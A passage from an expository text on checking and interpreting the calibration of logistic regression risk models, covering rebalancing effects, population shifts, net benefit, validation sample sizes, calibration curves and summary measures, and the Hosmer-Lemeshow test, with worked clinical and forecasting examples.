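In their simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found median intercepts of −4.5 or lower when the event rate was 1 percent, and −2.1 or lower when it was 10 percent. The log-odds of these event rates are −4.60 and −2.20, so the error is almost exactly the size the formula implies. Re-estimating only the intercept on the original data nearly always removed it. But the calibration slopes were often below 1 and worse than without rebalancing. Undersampling causes this by discarding data. With 2,500 cases and a 1 percent event rate, it left about 25 events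 and 25 non-events for a model with up to 24 predictors.

Real clinical data show the same pattern. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) refitted models for ten tasks with data on more than 600,000 patients. One was a logistic regression for coronary artery disease, which 11.1 percent of the patients had. Its calibration intercept was 0.05 with the original data and between −2.05 and −2.12 after three kinds of rebalancing, close to the log-odds of 11.1 percent (−2.08). Rebalancing also raised the Brier score from 0.089 to about 0.20. Across all tasks and types of model, it did not reliably improve discrimination.

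An intercept close to the log-odds of the event rate is therefore a useful sign that someone has balanced the data without correcting the predictions. In the same study, a model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even without resampling. Balanced class weights in the original model could explain this, since about 3 percent of the patients died.

The third kind of rebalancing in both studies, SMOTE, is harder to correct. It creates artificial events by interpolating between a real event and one of its nearest neighbors among the other events. This changes the distribution of predictor values among the events as well as their number. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested ensembles of decision trees on five datasets, found that the odds correction worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE. It still concludes that SMOTE usually improves discrimination enough to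 justify a small loss of calibration. Andersen and colleagues found no such improvement; the c statistic fell by a median of 0.01 after SMOTE. For logistic regression there is little reason to rebalance data that are already available. Case-control sampling, however, saves the expense of collecting thousands of uninformative non-events.

### A new mix of the same people

A model can also become miscalibrated when the risk at each value of its predictors stays the same. This differs from a shift in an omitted variable, which changes those risks. The original three-group model, with fitted values of 0.041, 0.217 and 0.641, comes from a population with equal groups. Now apply it to a population in which 10 percent of people have no risk factors, 80 percent have one and 10 percent have two. The average predicted risk is

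0.10 × 0.041 + 0.80 × 0.217 + 0.10 × 0.641 = 0.24

The true risks are still 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, so the event rate is only 0.16. The errors in the three groups canceled in the original population, but they don't cancel here because the middle group, where the model overestimates the risk, is too large. The calibration slope also rises from 1 to about 1.31.

A different mix can reverse the error. If 45 percent of people have no risk factors, 10 percent have one and 45 percent have two, the model predicts an average risk of 33 percent, but 37 percent have the event. Two hospitals could find opposite errors in the same model, even though patients with the same number of risk factors have the same risk in both. A saturated model would predict the risks correctly in either hospital.

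An analyst who knows the new mix can estimate this error before seeing any new outcomes, by weighting the original cases so that their predictors have the new distribution and then comparing the weighted average prediction with the weighted event rate. In the example, these are 24 and 16 percent. Refitting the model with the same weights gives predicted risks of about 0.012, 0.122 and 0.612, which have the right average in the new population but are still wrong for every group. Both the comparison and the refitting assume that the risk given the predictors is the same in the new population, and that the original data contain enough people of every kind found there.

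### What happens to real models elsewhere

Several of these problems usually occur together. Reps, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases*, developed lasso logistic regressions for 21 outcomes in patients with treated depression, separately in each of five large American databases. They used up to 500,000 patients per database, so overfitting should have been slight for the more common outcomes. Calibration was still consistently poor when they applied the models to a database not used to fit them. Averaging models from several databases generally improved discrimination, but the averaged models also needed recalibration.

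Calibration results sometimes suggest which problem dominates. *Development and validation of a nomogram for early prediction* describes a model for liver injury in sepsis, developed on 508 patients.

| Patients | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.024 | 0.953 |
| Testing | 0.025 | 0.643 |
| Another region | 0.945 | 0.600 |

In the testing group, the slope fell sharply but the intercept stayed near zero, as is usual with overfitting. In the other region, the slope was only slightly lower, but the odds of liver injury were about 2.6 times as high as predicted (e^0.945). Overfitting does not normally shift everyone's risk in one direction, so the population there probably differed in its mix of patients, in unrecorded causes, or in how doctors recorded the outcome.

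Predictions can also be too close to the average in a new population. *Hemoptysis risk in hospitalized patients with bronchiectasis* describes a model that predicts whether patients with a chronic lung disease will cough up blood. Its calibration slope in external data was 2.77. In the third of patients at lowest risk, the average prediction was 21.4 percent, but 2.9 percent had the event. In the highest third, the average prediction was 51.0 percent, and 65.7 percent had it. The overall averages were close, at about 36 percent predicted and 34 percent observed, so a check of mean calibration alone would have missed the problem. But the sample was probably small, since one event among 35 patients would give a rate of 2.9 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the slope is wide, from 1.5 to 4.0.

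Small validation samples can also make it impossible to tell whether a model has become outdated. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery* describes a model that predicts death within 180 days of a heart infection. The researchers fitted it to 155 patients from 2008 to 2017 and applied it unchanged to 123 patients from 2018 to 2026. In the later group, the calibration slope was 1.03, but the model predicted 27.3 percent mortality and observed mortality was 34.7 percent. Because only 41 of these patients died, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of observed to predicted mortality runs from 0.93 to 1.88. The model may therefore still be accurate on average, or it may predict only about half of the deaths.

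## Deciding whether a calibration check is needed

Almost any logistic regression could be miscalibrated, because of the wrong functional form, a small sample or a change of population. But a check takes time and requires outcome data, and some errors have no practical effect. Whether a check is needed therefore depends on whether an error of plausible size would change what users do with the fitted values.

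### What each use requires

| Use of the fitted values | Calibration required | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases | none | c statistic on new cases |
| Estimating the average risk in the population used for fitting | mean | none after plain maximum likelihood, otherwise compare the totals |
| Acting above a threshold | moderate, near the threshold | event frequencies just below and just above the threshold |
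| Multiplying the risk by a cost | moderate, also among cases with similar costs | predicted and actual costs at several levels of risk and cost |
| Combining the risk with other probabilities | moderate over the whole range | calibration curve, especially near 0 and 1 |
| Quoting the risk to a person | moderate over the whole range | calibration curve with its uncertainty |
| Any of these in another population | the same as above, for that use | the same check with outcomes from that population, including the totals for an average |

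A clinic that has room for 50 patients a week and wants the 50 at highest risk only needs the model to rank patients correctly. It needs calibrated probabilities if it also has to decide whether the fiftieth patient's risk is high enough to justify treatment. If it only needs an average risk, the balance property makes the mean fitted value equal the outcome rate, but only for the whole population and for subgroups that have their own term in the model.

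Suppose a lender estimates losses by multiplying each borrower's predicted risk of default by the amount owed. If the amount is a predictor in the model, its score equation makes the predicted losses add up to the actual losses in the fitting data. If it is not, even moderate calibration does not guarantee an accurate total. For example, suppose the moderately calibrated predictions of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40 are for groups with true risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, and the loans are $1,000, $1,000 and $10,000. The predicted loss for one borrower from each group totals $4,500, but the true expected loss is $7,200.

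Errors can also grow when a user combines probabilities. If a test is ten times as likely to be positive in people with a disease as in people without it, a positive result multiplies the odds by 10. In the middle group of the three-group example, this raises the predicted risk from 0.217 to 0.74 and the true risk from 0.10 to 0.53, so the error grows from 0.12 to 0.21. Multiplying small probabilities can produce even larger proportional errors. If three independent safeguards each fail with probability 0.10 but a model predicts 0.041 for each, the estimated chance that all three fail is 14 times too low.

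Van Calster and colleagues use in vitro fertilization as an example of predictions quoted to patients. A model that greatly overestimates the chance of a live birth gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them well. Strong calibration would suit this use better, but nobody can check it when the predictors are continuous, so the doctor should at least say which group of patients the number describes. Even an accurate probability can mislead people. In experiments, *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found that probabilistic election forecasts confused many people and made them more certain of the outcome.

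### Models that need more or less checking

A saturated model with hundreds of cases for every combination of predictor values has little need of a calibration check in the population it was fitted in. Among other models, a check is least needed when the model has both a flexible form, with splines or tested interactions, and many events per coefficient. Many events alone are not enough, since the three-group model has 900 events for two coefficients and still needs a check.

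A check is more necessary if the model has few events per coefficient, a default penalty, rebalanced training data or continuous predictors entered as straight lines. It is most necessary in a new population, because the original data cannot show what has changed. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients, 31 percent of whom had the disease. The model predicted too much risk among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though the disease was more common there, at 44 percent. The same hospital a few years later can also be a new population if treatments or referrals have changed.

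### Net benefit

Net benefit measures what miscalibration costs when people act on a threshold. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least t, where t is the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good. At that risk, the benefit to the share t who would have the event balances the harm to the share 1 − t who would not. One unnecessary treatment therefore does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as one necessary treatment does good, which gives

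net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, TP (true positives) is the number of treated people who would have the event, and FP (false positives) is the number of treated people who would not.

In the three-group example, suppose the threshold is 15 percent, so that the weight t/(1 − t) is 0.176. The fitted values are 0.041, 0.217 and 0.641, so the doctors treat the two higher groups. Of 3,000 people they treat 2,000, of whom 800 would have the event and 1,200 would not. The net benefit is 800/3,000 − 0.176 × 1,200/3,000, or 0.196 per person. Doctors who knew the true risks would treat only the highest group, for a net benefit of 700/3,000 − 0.176 × 300/3,000, or 0.216. The difference of 0.020 is equivalent to treating 20 fewer people who would have the event for every 1,000 people, with no change in unnecessary treatments.

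| Threshold | Using the model | Using the true risks | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.246 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 15% | 0.196 | 0.216 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.133 | 0.133 | −0.400 |
| 65% | 0 | 0.048 | −1.000 |

Treating no one always has a net benefit of 0. At a threshold of 50 percent, the miscalibration does no harm, because predicted and true risks lead to treating the same people. It can do harm only if the threshold lies between a group's predicted risk and its true risk. At a threshold of 5 percent, using the model is worse than treating everyone, because it withholds treatment from the lowest group, whose true risk is twice the threshold. This happens even though the model's calibration slope and intercept are perfect. Van Calster and colleagues warn that weak calibration, unlike moderate calibration, does not rule out such harm.

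Two event rates are enough to tell whether a model beats the default strategies. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that using a model is better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among people at or above the threshold t exceeds t. It is better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among people below the threshold is less than t. In the example with a threshold of 15 percent, these rates are 40 and 10 percent, so the model beats both strategies, although the doctors still treat a group they should not treat.

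Finding that remaining loss requires event frequencies near the threshold. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) prove in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that, if the event rate rises with the predicted risk, a model's net benefit is as high as any recalibration could make it if and only if the model is calibrated at the threshold. Their example is an American guideline that recommends statins above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5 percent. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who would have the event is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not. There is evidence that the guideline's risk calculator substantially overestimates risk. If it does, doctors who follow the guideline treat too many people.

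Calibration may need less checking when the goal is to compare two models. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration lowered each model's net benefit but had little effect on the difference in net benefit between models with similar miscalibration.

### When miscalibration makes a model harmful

The danger of miscalibration depends on both the direction of the error and the position of the threshold. In *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) simulated 500,000 people at a time with known risks, then distorted those risks in various ways. The distortions reduced net benefit, and some made the model worse than a default strategy.

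| Error in the predicted risks | Where the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Too high | thresholds above the event rate (worse than treating no one) |
| Too low | thresholds below the event rate (worse than treating everyone) |
| Too extreme | both |
| Too close to the average | nowhere |

At worst, predictions that are too close to the average all fall on the same side of the threshold, and doctors treat everyone or no one, as they would have without the model. The losses were smaller for models that ranked people well and for thresholds near the event rate. A user who knows the event rate and the threshold can therefore tell which error to look for.

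Van Calster and Vickers found the same patterns in real data. NICE Framingham, which overestimates cardiovascular risk, was harmful at thresholds of around 20 percent and higher, in a population where fewer than 9 percent of people had the event. Another model, developed on 150 Norwegian patients, predicts whether the lymph nodes of men treated for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue. In 315 American patients, its calibration slope was 0.53, and it was harmful at thresholds up to 15 percent and between 65 and 90 percent. Recalibration removed the harm, but this is probably optimistic because the model was recalibrated and tested on the same patients.

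### How many events a check needs

A common rule of thumb, which Van Calster and colleagues also recommend, is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the calibration slope and intercept, and 200 of each to estimate a calibration curve. Later work suggests that this is often too few. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) calculates the sample size needed to evaluate a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, 43 percent of whom deteriorate. Estimating the calibration slope with a 95 percent confidence interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients, including 408 events. Estimating the c statistic with an interval 0.1 wide requires only 347 patients.

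They also simulated many checks of this model, assuming it was perfectly calibrated, to see how much the calibration curves would vary by chance.

| Events in the check | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With 100 events, a perfect model could easily appear wrong by 0.10. Beyond about 400 events, the curves improve slowly, and Riley and colleagues doubt that adding more patients is worthwhile. An analyst who already has a dataset can run the same simulation at that dataset's size before deciding whether a check would be informative.

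The precision of an estimated calibration slope depends on the spread of the predicted risks as well as the number of events. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that the slope is hard to estimate when all the predicted risks are similar. In the setting where the risks varied least, the 95 percent interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. For a model of deep vein thrombosis with well-spread predictions, 100 events gave an average width of 0.46, and reducing it to 0.2 took 531 events.

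These figures are for measuring calibration precisely, and a single decision may need less data. If a check in the three-group example includes 100 people from each group, or about 90 events in total, the observed event rate in the middle group has an 88 percent chance of differing significantly from the predicted 0.217. It has a 93 percent chance of being below 15 percent, which would correctly lead doctors who use that threshold to stop treating the group. This example is favorable because the error is large and everyone in a group has the same prediction.

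*The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for calculating how much net benefit a check of a given size can be expected to add by leading to better decisions. The analyst simulates many possible truths that fit current knowledge, simulates a check for each, and picks the strategy that looks best in the simulated data (using the model, treating everyone or treating no one). The value of the check is the average true net benefit of these choices minus that of the best choice without a check. The optimal sample size maximizes this value multiplied by the number of future decisions, minus the cost of data collection.

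*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports a covid-19 case study in which this approach required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. The smaller number is appropriate if only one threshold matters. Someone who will quote the risks to patients, or whose threshold may change, needs the larger number.

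### Forecasts with too few outcomes to check

Presidential elections, major wars and rare disasters produce far too few outcomes to reach any of these sample sizes. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate how long a check would take under generous assumptions. A forecaster who picks the winner 75 percent of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Comparing good forecasters takes far longer. If the favorite's true chance is always 0.89, a forecaster who says 0.89 needs 2,588 years to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score than a rival who says 0.85.

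State results provide less evidence about calibration than the same number of independent results would, because polling errors tend to affect many states at once. If the errors in any two of N states have correlation ρ, the N results provide as much evidence as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 51 results and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five independent results per election.

*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), a reply on a statistics blog, objects that Grimmer and colleagues discard information by counting only wins and losses. Forecasters also predict the vote margin, and a landslide provides more information than a narrow win. A calculation supports this objection. Suppose a model predicts a lead of 2 points and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives the leader a 75 percent chance of winning.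 Ten past margins would determine that standard deviation to within about 22 percent, which puts the chance of winning between roughly 71 and 80 percent. Estimating the chance from ten wins and losses would give a standard error of 14 percentage points. But the calculation assumes unbiased forecasts and normal errors, and ten elections are too few to test either assumption well. The post accepts that the record cannot determine which of several reasonable forecasts is best.

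A short record can still rule out some forecasts. If a disaster has not happened in 50 years, and the years are independent and equally risky, the 95 percent upper limit on its annual probability is 5.8 percent, so forecasts of 0.1 percent and 5 percent both fit this record. But if the disaster then occurs within ten years, the 0.1 percent forecast looks poor, because it implied only a 1 percent chance of that. Very confident forecasts are therefore easier to refute than to confirm. The blog post gives the example of models that put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 at 99 percent.

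When there are some events but not many, a forecaster can report the ratio of observed to predicted events with its uncertainty. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is about 1/√(number of events). The 95 percent interval therefore extends about 22 percent above the estimate with 100 events and 86 percent above it with 10.

With fewer events than that, an honest forecaster reports how many outcomes the record contains, says that the probability depends on an untested model, and gives the range of probabilities from other plausible models. Success at forecasting related events, such as congressional races, is some evidence for the model, but Grimmer and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to presidential elections. The range may be enough for a decision even if nobody can check the probability. If a flood barrier is worth building at any annual risk above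 0.1 percent, and the plausible models give between 0.3 and 2 percent, the town should build it whichever of those models is right.

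## How to compare predicted risks with observed frequencies

A calibration check compares each predicted risk with the event frequency among the cases that received it. If a model has a continuous predictor, most predicted risks occur only once, so the observed frequency for each of those is either 0 or 1. The analyst therefore has to combine cases with similar predicted risks, and the result can depend on how they are combined.

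### Choosing the cases

The check should use new cases, not the ones used to fit the model. In the fitting data, the calibration slope is always 1 and the intercept always 0, and overfitting makes the rest of the calibration curve look better than it would for new cases.

The simplest way to get cases that the model was not fitted to is to set some aside beforehand, but this is wasteful in a small dataset. With 100 events, holding out 30 percent of the cases leaves about 70 events for the fit and only 30 for the check, too few for a useful calibration curve. Cross-validation uses every case for both purposes, because the analyst predicts the risks in each part of the data with a model fitted to the rest. If the analyst used the data to choose the predictors or a penalty, they have to repeat that choice in each fit, or the held-out outcomes will have influenced the model.

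The bootstrap estimates how much better a model's calibration looks in the data used to fit it than it would in new data. The analyst refits the model in each bootstrap sample and calculates a measure of calibration for the refitted model, both in that sample and in the original data. The average difference is the optimism, which the analyst subtracts from the original model's result. For example, the calibration slope is exactly 1 in every bootstrap sample. If the refitted models have an average slope of 0.85 in the original data, the optimism is 0.15 and the corrected slope is 0.85, which is also the bootstrap estimate of the shrinkage factor.

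All three methods estimate calibration for new cases from the same population. Van Calster and colleagues recommend focusing on the slope here, because the average predicted risk matches the event rate almost automatically. When the model is checked in another population, they recommend examining the intercept and the whole curve as well.

Related cases have to be on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. If one of a patient's hospital admissions is in the fitting data and another is in the test data, the model has been fitted to something close to the test case. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, planned to split a hospital cohort by admission. Because some patients had several admissions, Ebrahim instead kept one admission for each of the 70,000 patients and split the cohort by patient. Related cases also provide less information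 than the same number of independent cases. If 250 patients have four admissions each and any two outcomes from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 admissions determine the event rate only as precisely as 400 independent ones. An analyst who keeps all the admissions should therefore resample whole patients when calculating uncertainty.

### Calibration curves from bins

De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, describes three ways to estimate a calibration curve: bins, a logistic regression and a smoother.

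To use bins, the analyst sorts the cases by predicted risk, divides them into groups, and plots each group's event rate against its average predicted risk. The model predicts too little risk where points lie above the diagonal and too much where they lie below it. In the three-group example, each group serves as a bin, and the points are (0.041, 0.10), (0.217, 0.10) and (0.641, 0.70). The curve is therefore above the diagonal at both ends and below it in the middle.

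Most data have no natural bins, and the choice of bins can greatly change the calibration curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, Niger. Dividing the forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 bins of equal width gave drastically different curves, and the 10-bin curve had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 0.25. Some bins contained few days, so moving a boundary slightly could change the observed frequency of rain a great deal. Wider bins are more stable, but they can combine cases with opposite errors.

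### Logistic and smoothed curves

The logistic method uses the same regression as the calibration slope, so its curve is always a straight line on the log-odds scale. In the three-group example, this line is exactly the diagonal, so the calibration looks perfect.

A smoother can fit a curved relationship between predicted risk and event frequency. Loess estimates the frequency at each predicted risk from the outcomes of cases with similar predicted risks, giving the closest cases the most weight. Another way to estimate the curve is a logistic regression of the outcome on a restricted cubic spline of the predicted risk.

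A spline works much better if the analyst first converts the predicted risks to log-odds. *Using restricted cubic splines to assess the calibration of clinical prediction models* (Rhodes, 2022) reports a simulation in which splines in the raw predicted risks, the default in the available R functions, wrongly suggested that correctly specified models were miscalibrated. The likely reason is that a spline with a few knots and straight ends cannot follow a curve that bends sharply near 0 and 1. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the log-odds of the event form such a curve when plotted against the predicted risk. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 0.04. Plotted against the log-odds of the predicted risk, they form a straight line, which any spline can reproduce.

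Smoothers are also unreliable where there are few observations. In a simulation of count predictions, De Cock Campo compared the true expected values with 1,000 outcomes. Even though these predictions were perfect, the smoothed curve left the diagonal at high values, where it depended on a few observations. A histogram of the predicted risks below the curve helps readers see where data are sparse.

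### Isotonic regression and the CORP method

Isotonic regression assumes only that the event frequency never falls as the predicted risk rises, so the analyst does not have to choose bins or a degree of smoothing. It finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the outcomes. The standard algorithm for this is pool-adjacent-violators.

| Predicted risk | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
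|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first pooling | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| After the second pooling | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The algorithm goes through the outcomes in order of predicted risk. The fourth outcome, 0, is lower than the third, 1, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.50. The second value, 1, is now higher than the third, so the algorithm averages the second, third and fourth outcomes, which gives 2/3. No value is now higher than the one after it, so the algorithm stops.

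Each flat stretch of the isotonic regression fit is a bin, and its height is the event rate of the cases in it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) uses this to prove that the fit has zero calibration error in the data used to produce it. The proof does not show that the fit is calibrated for new cases, which matters when someone uses isotonic regression to correct predictions instead of checking them.

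Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call a calibration curve drawn in this way a CORP reliability diagram, where CORP stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and pool-adjacent-violators. They applied it to rain forecasts for Niamey from the leading European weather model, which runs 52 simulations and uses the share with rain as the forecast probability. The algorithm put forecasts between 17 and 38 percent in one bin, and it rained on 12.5 percent of those days. It put forecasts between 40 and 81 percent in another, and it rained on 48.1 percent of those days. The forecast probabilities were therefore too high over most of this range.

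In their simulations, CORP curves were closer to the true curve than binned ones at every sample size, whether the number of bins was fixed or grew with the data. But the true curve was always the diagonal, which fits the assumption that event frequency never falls as predicted risk rises. When it does fall, isotonic regression cannot show it. Suppose three groups of equal size have event rates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, in order of predicted risk. The CORP curve gives 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25, which hides the drop from the second group to the third. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that such violations appear as horizontal segments, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes isotonic regression as suboptimal when they occur. A long flat stretch in a CORP curve is a good reason to draw a smoothed curve too, because a smoother can show a dip.

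### Uncertainty bands

Even a perfectly calibrated model's curve deviates from the diagonal by chance, so the analyst needs to know how much deviation to expect. Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish consistency bands from confidence bands. A consistency band shows where the curve would usually fall if the model were calibrated. To draw it, the analyst simulates new outcomes from the predicted risks many times, redraws the curve each time, and shades the range that contains, for example, 90 percent of the curves at each predicted risk. This band surrounds the diagonal, and a curve outside it is evidence of miscalibration. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows which true event frequencies are compatible with the data. It is more useful for a decision because it shows how wrong a predicted risk might be.

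More data narrow the bands slowly. Halving the typical error of a CORP curve requires four times as many cases if the predicted risks take only a few values, and eight times as many if they are continuous.

Most bands are pointwise: a 95 percent band has a 95 percent chance of covering the true frequency at each predicted risk taken separately. The chance that it misses the curve somewhere can be much higher than 5 percent. In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) constructed a band that covers the whole curve at once. They assume that event frequencies never fall as the predicted risk rises. The average true risk in any block of cases with neighboring predicted risks is then at least as high as the true frequency at the block's lowest predicted risk. An upper confidence limit for the block's average is therefore also an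 upper limit for the true frequency at that predicted risk and at all lower ones. At each predicted risk, the top of the band is the lowest limit that applies there, after a correction for the number of blocks. The bottom follows from the same argument in reverse.

This guarantee makes the band wide, and Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend at least 5,000 cases. They also question simpler methods. Theory shows that ordinary resampling can fail for isotonic regression, although the 2020 simulations found roughly correct coverage. The GiViTI calibration belt, a popular alternative in medicine, is a band around a polynomial in the log-odds of the predicted risk. In the 2022 simulations, it rarely had the right coverage unless the model was perfectly calibrated or such a polynomial could fit the true curve.

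### Summary measures

Readers often want one number instead of a curve. The expected calibration error is the average distance between event rate and predicted risk over the bins, weighted by the number of cases:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |event rate in bin b − average predicted risk in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. In the three-group example the distances are 0.059, 0.117 and 0.059, so the expected calibration error is 0.078.

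The integrated calibration index replaces the bins with a smoothed curve. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, credit it to Austin and Steyerberg and define it as

integrated calibration index = (1/n) Σ |p − g(p)|

where p is a case's predicted risk and g(p) is the height of the curve at that risk. They use loess for fewer than 1,000 cases and cubic splines for more.

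| Measure | Three-group model | Best attainable | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | curved errors |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | errors that cancel in the total |
| Expected calibration error | 0.078 | 0 | errors that cancel within a bin |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.078 | 0 | large errors at rare predicted risks |
| Brier score | 0.137 | 0.130 | whether the loss comes from calibration or ranking |

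The integrated calibration index is 0.078 if the curve passes through the three event rates, but it would be 0 if the analyst used a logistic curve as the smoother. A report should therefore state which smoother was used. Neither this index nor the expected calibration error shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

Binning biases the expected calibration error in opposite directions. Wide bins make it too small. Ten equal-width bins keep the three groups separate, but four bins put the predicted risks of 0.041 and 0.217 together. The average predicted risk in that shared bin is 0.129 and the event rate is 0.10, so the errors partly cancel. The expected calibration error drops to 0.039 with four bins and to 0 with a single bin.

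Small bins inflate the expected calibration error because chance differences between event rate and predicted risk add to it whether they are positive or negative. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has predicted risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and is checked with ten bins of 20 cases each. The event rate in a bin with predicted risk p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/20), and its average absolute error is about 0.8 times that. Averaging over the bins gives an expected calibration error of about 0.07, so a perfect model would look almost as badly calibrated as the three-group model really is. Even with 200 cases per bin, the error is 0.022. An analyst can calculate this baseline for any dataset by simulating outcomes from the predicted risks, and should compare the observed value with it instead of with 0.

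The Brier score needs no bins, but 0.137 means little on its own. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the event rate. Miscalibration is how much the score falls when we replace each predicted risk with its value on the CORP curve. Discrimination is how much lower these recalibrated risks score than the constant forecast. For the three groups, these parts explain why predictions that are wrong for everyone can have the better Brier score.

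| Predicted risks | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.041, 0.217, 0.641 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.137 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.173 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.130 |

The moderately calibrated predictions of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40 have no miscalibration, but they lose more in discrimination than the halved risks lose in calibration. Fernandes Machado and colleagues warn that choosing a model by its calibration error alone can select a poor one, because calibration measures cannot detect when predictions vary much less than the true risks.

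In the Niamey data, the leading European model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its miscalibration was 0.066 and its discrimination was 0.044, so calibrated forecasts with the same ranking would have scored 0.200. Part of the 0.066 is due to chance, because the data cover only 86 days and the CORP curve also fits the noise in the outcomes.

### Different names for the same measures

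Papers name the levels of calibration differently, so readers comparing results should check the definitions. Ebrahim's master's thesis, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026), uses both "strong calibration" and "perfect" for the level that Van Calster and colleagues call moderate calibration. The thesis pairs this level with the calibration slope, but later gives examples where the slope is 1 and the calibration curve is clearly wrong.

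The word "intercept" is ambiguous too. De Cock Campo estimates the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, as is usual in medicine. Ebrahim and El-Kotory estimate the intercept and slope in the same regression. The two intercepts can differ greatly if the slope is not 1. Suppose all the predicted risks are close to 0.05, and the regression gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. The log-odds of 0.05 are −2.94, and half of that is −1.47, which corresponds to an event rate of 0.19. Events are then almost four times as common as predicted, even though the intercept is 0, as it would be for a perfectly calibrated model.

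### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

A formal test checks whether the predicted and observed numbers of events differ by more than would be expected by chance. The best known, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, has four steps.

1. Sort the cases by predicted risk and divide them into groups, usually ten of equal size.
2. In each group, count the observed events, o, and add up the predicted risks to get the expected events, e.
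3. Calculate (o − e)²/(n·p(1 − p)) for each group, where n is its size and p its average predicted risk, and add the results.
4. Compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution. In the fitting data the degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus 2. In new data they equal the number of groups, because the analyst has not fitted anything to those data.

The three-group model has only three predicted risks, so it allows at most three groups, which leaves one degree of freedom. The following calculation assumes 20 people in each group and events at the true rates.

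| Predicted risk | Observed events | Expected events | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.041 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.74 |
| 0.217 | 2 | 4.35 | 1.62 |
| 0.641 | 14 | 12.83 | 0.30 |

The sum, a Pearson statistic, is 3.66, with a p-value of about 0.056, so the model passes at the usual 5 percent level. The p-value is only approximate, because the chi-squared distribution requires reasonably large expected counts, at least 5 by a common rule, and nearly half of the statistic comes from a group with less than one expected event.

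With 100 people per group and the same frequencies, the statistic is 18.3 and p is about 0.00002, although the model's errors are the same size as before. For given errors, the statistic grows in proportion to the number of cases, so the test can miss a serious error in a small sample and find a trivial one statistically significant in a large sample. With 10,000 people per group, errors about a tenth as large would give roughly the same p-value.

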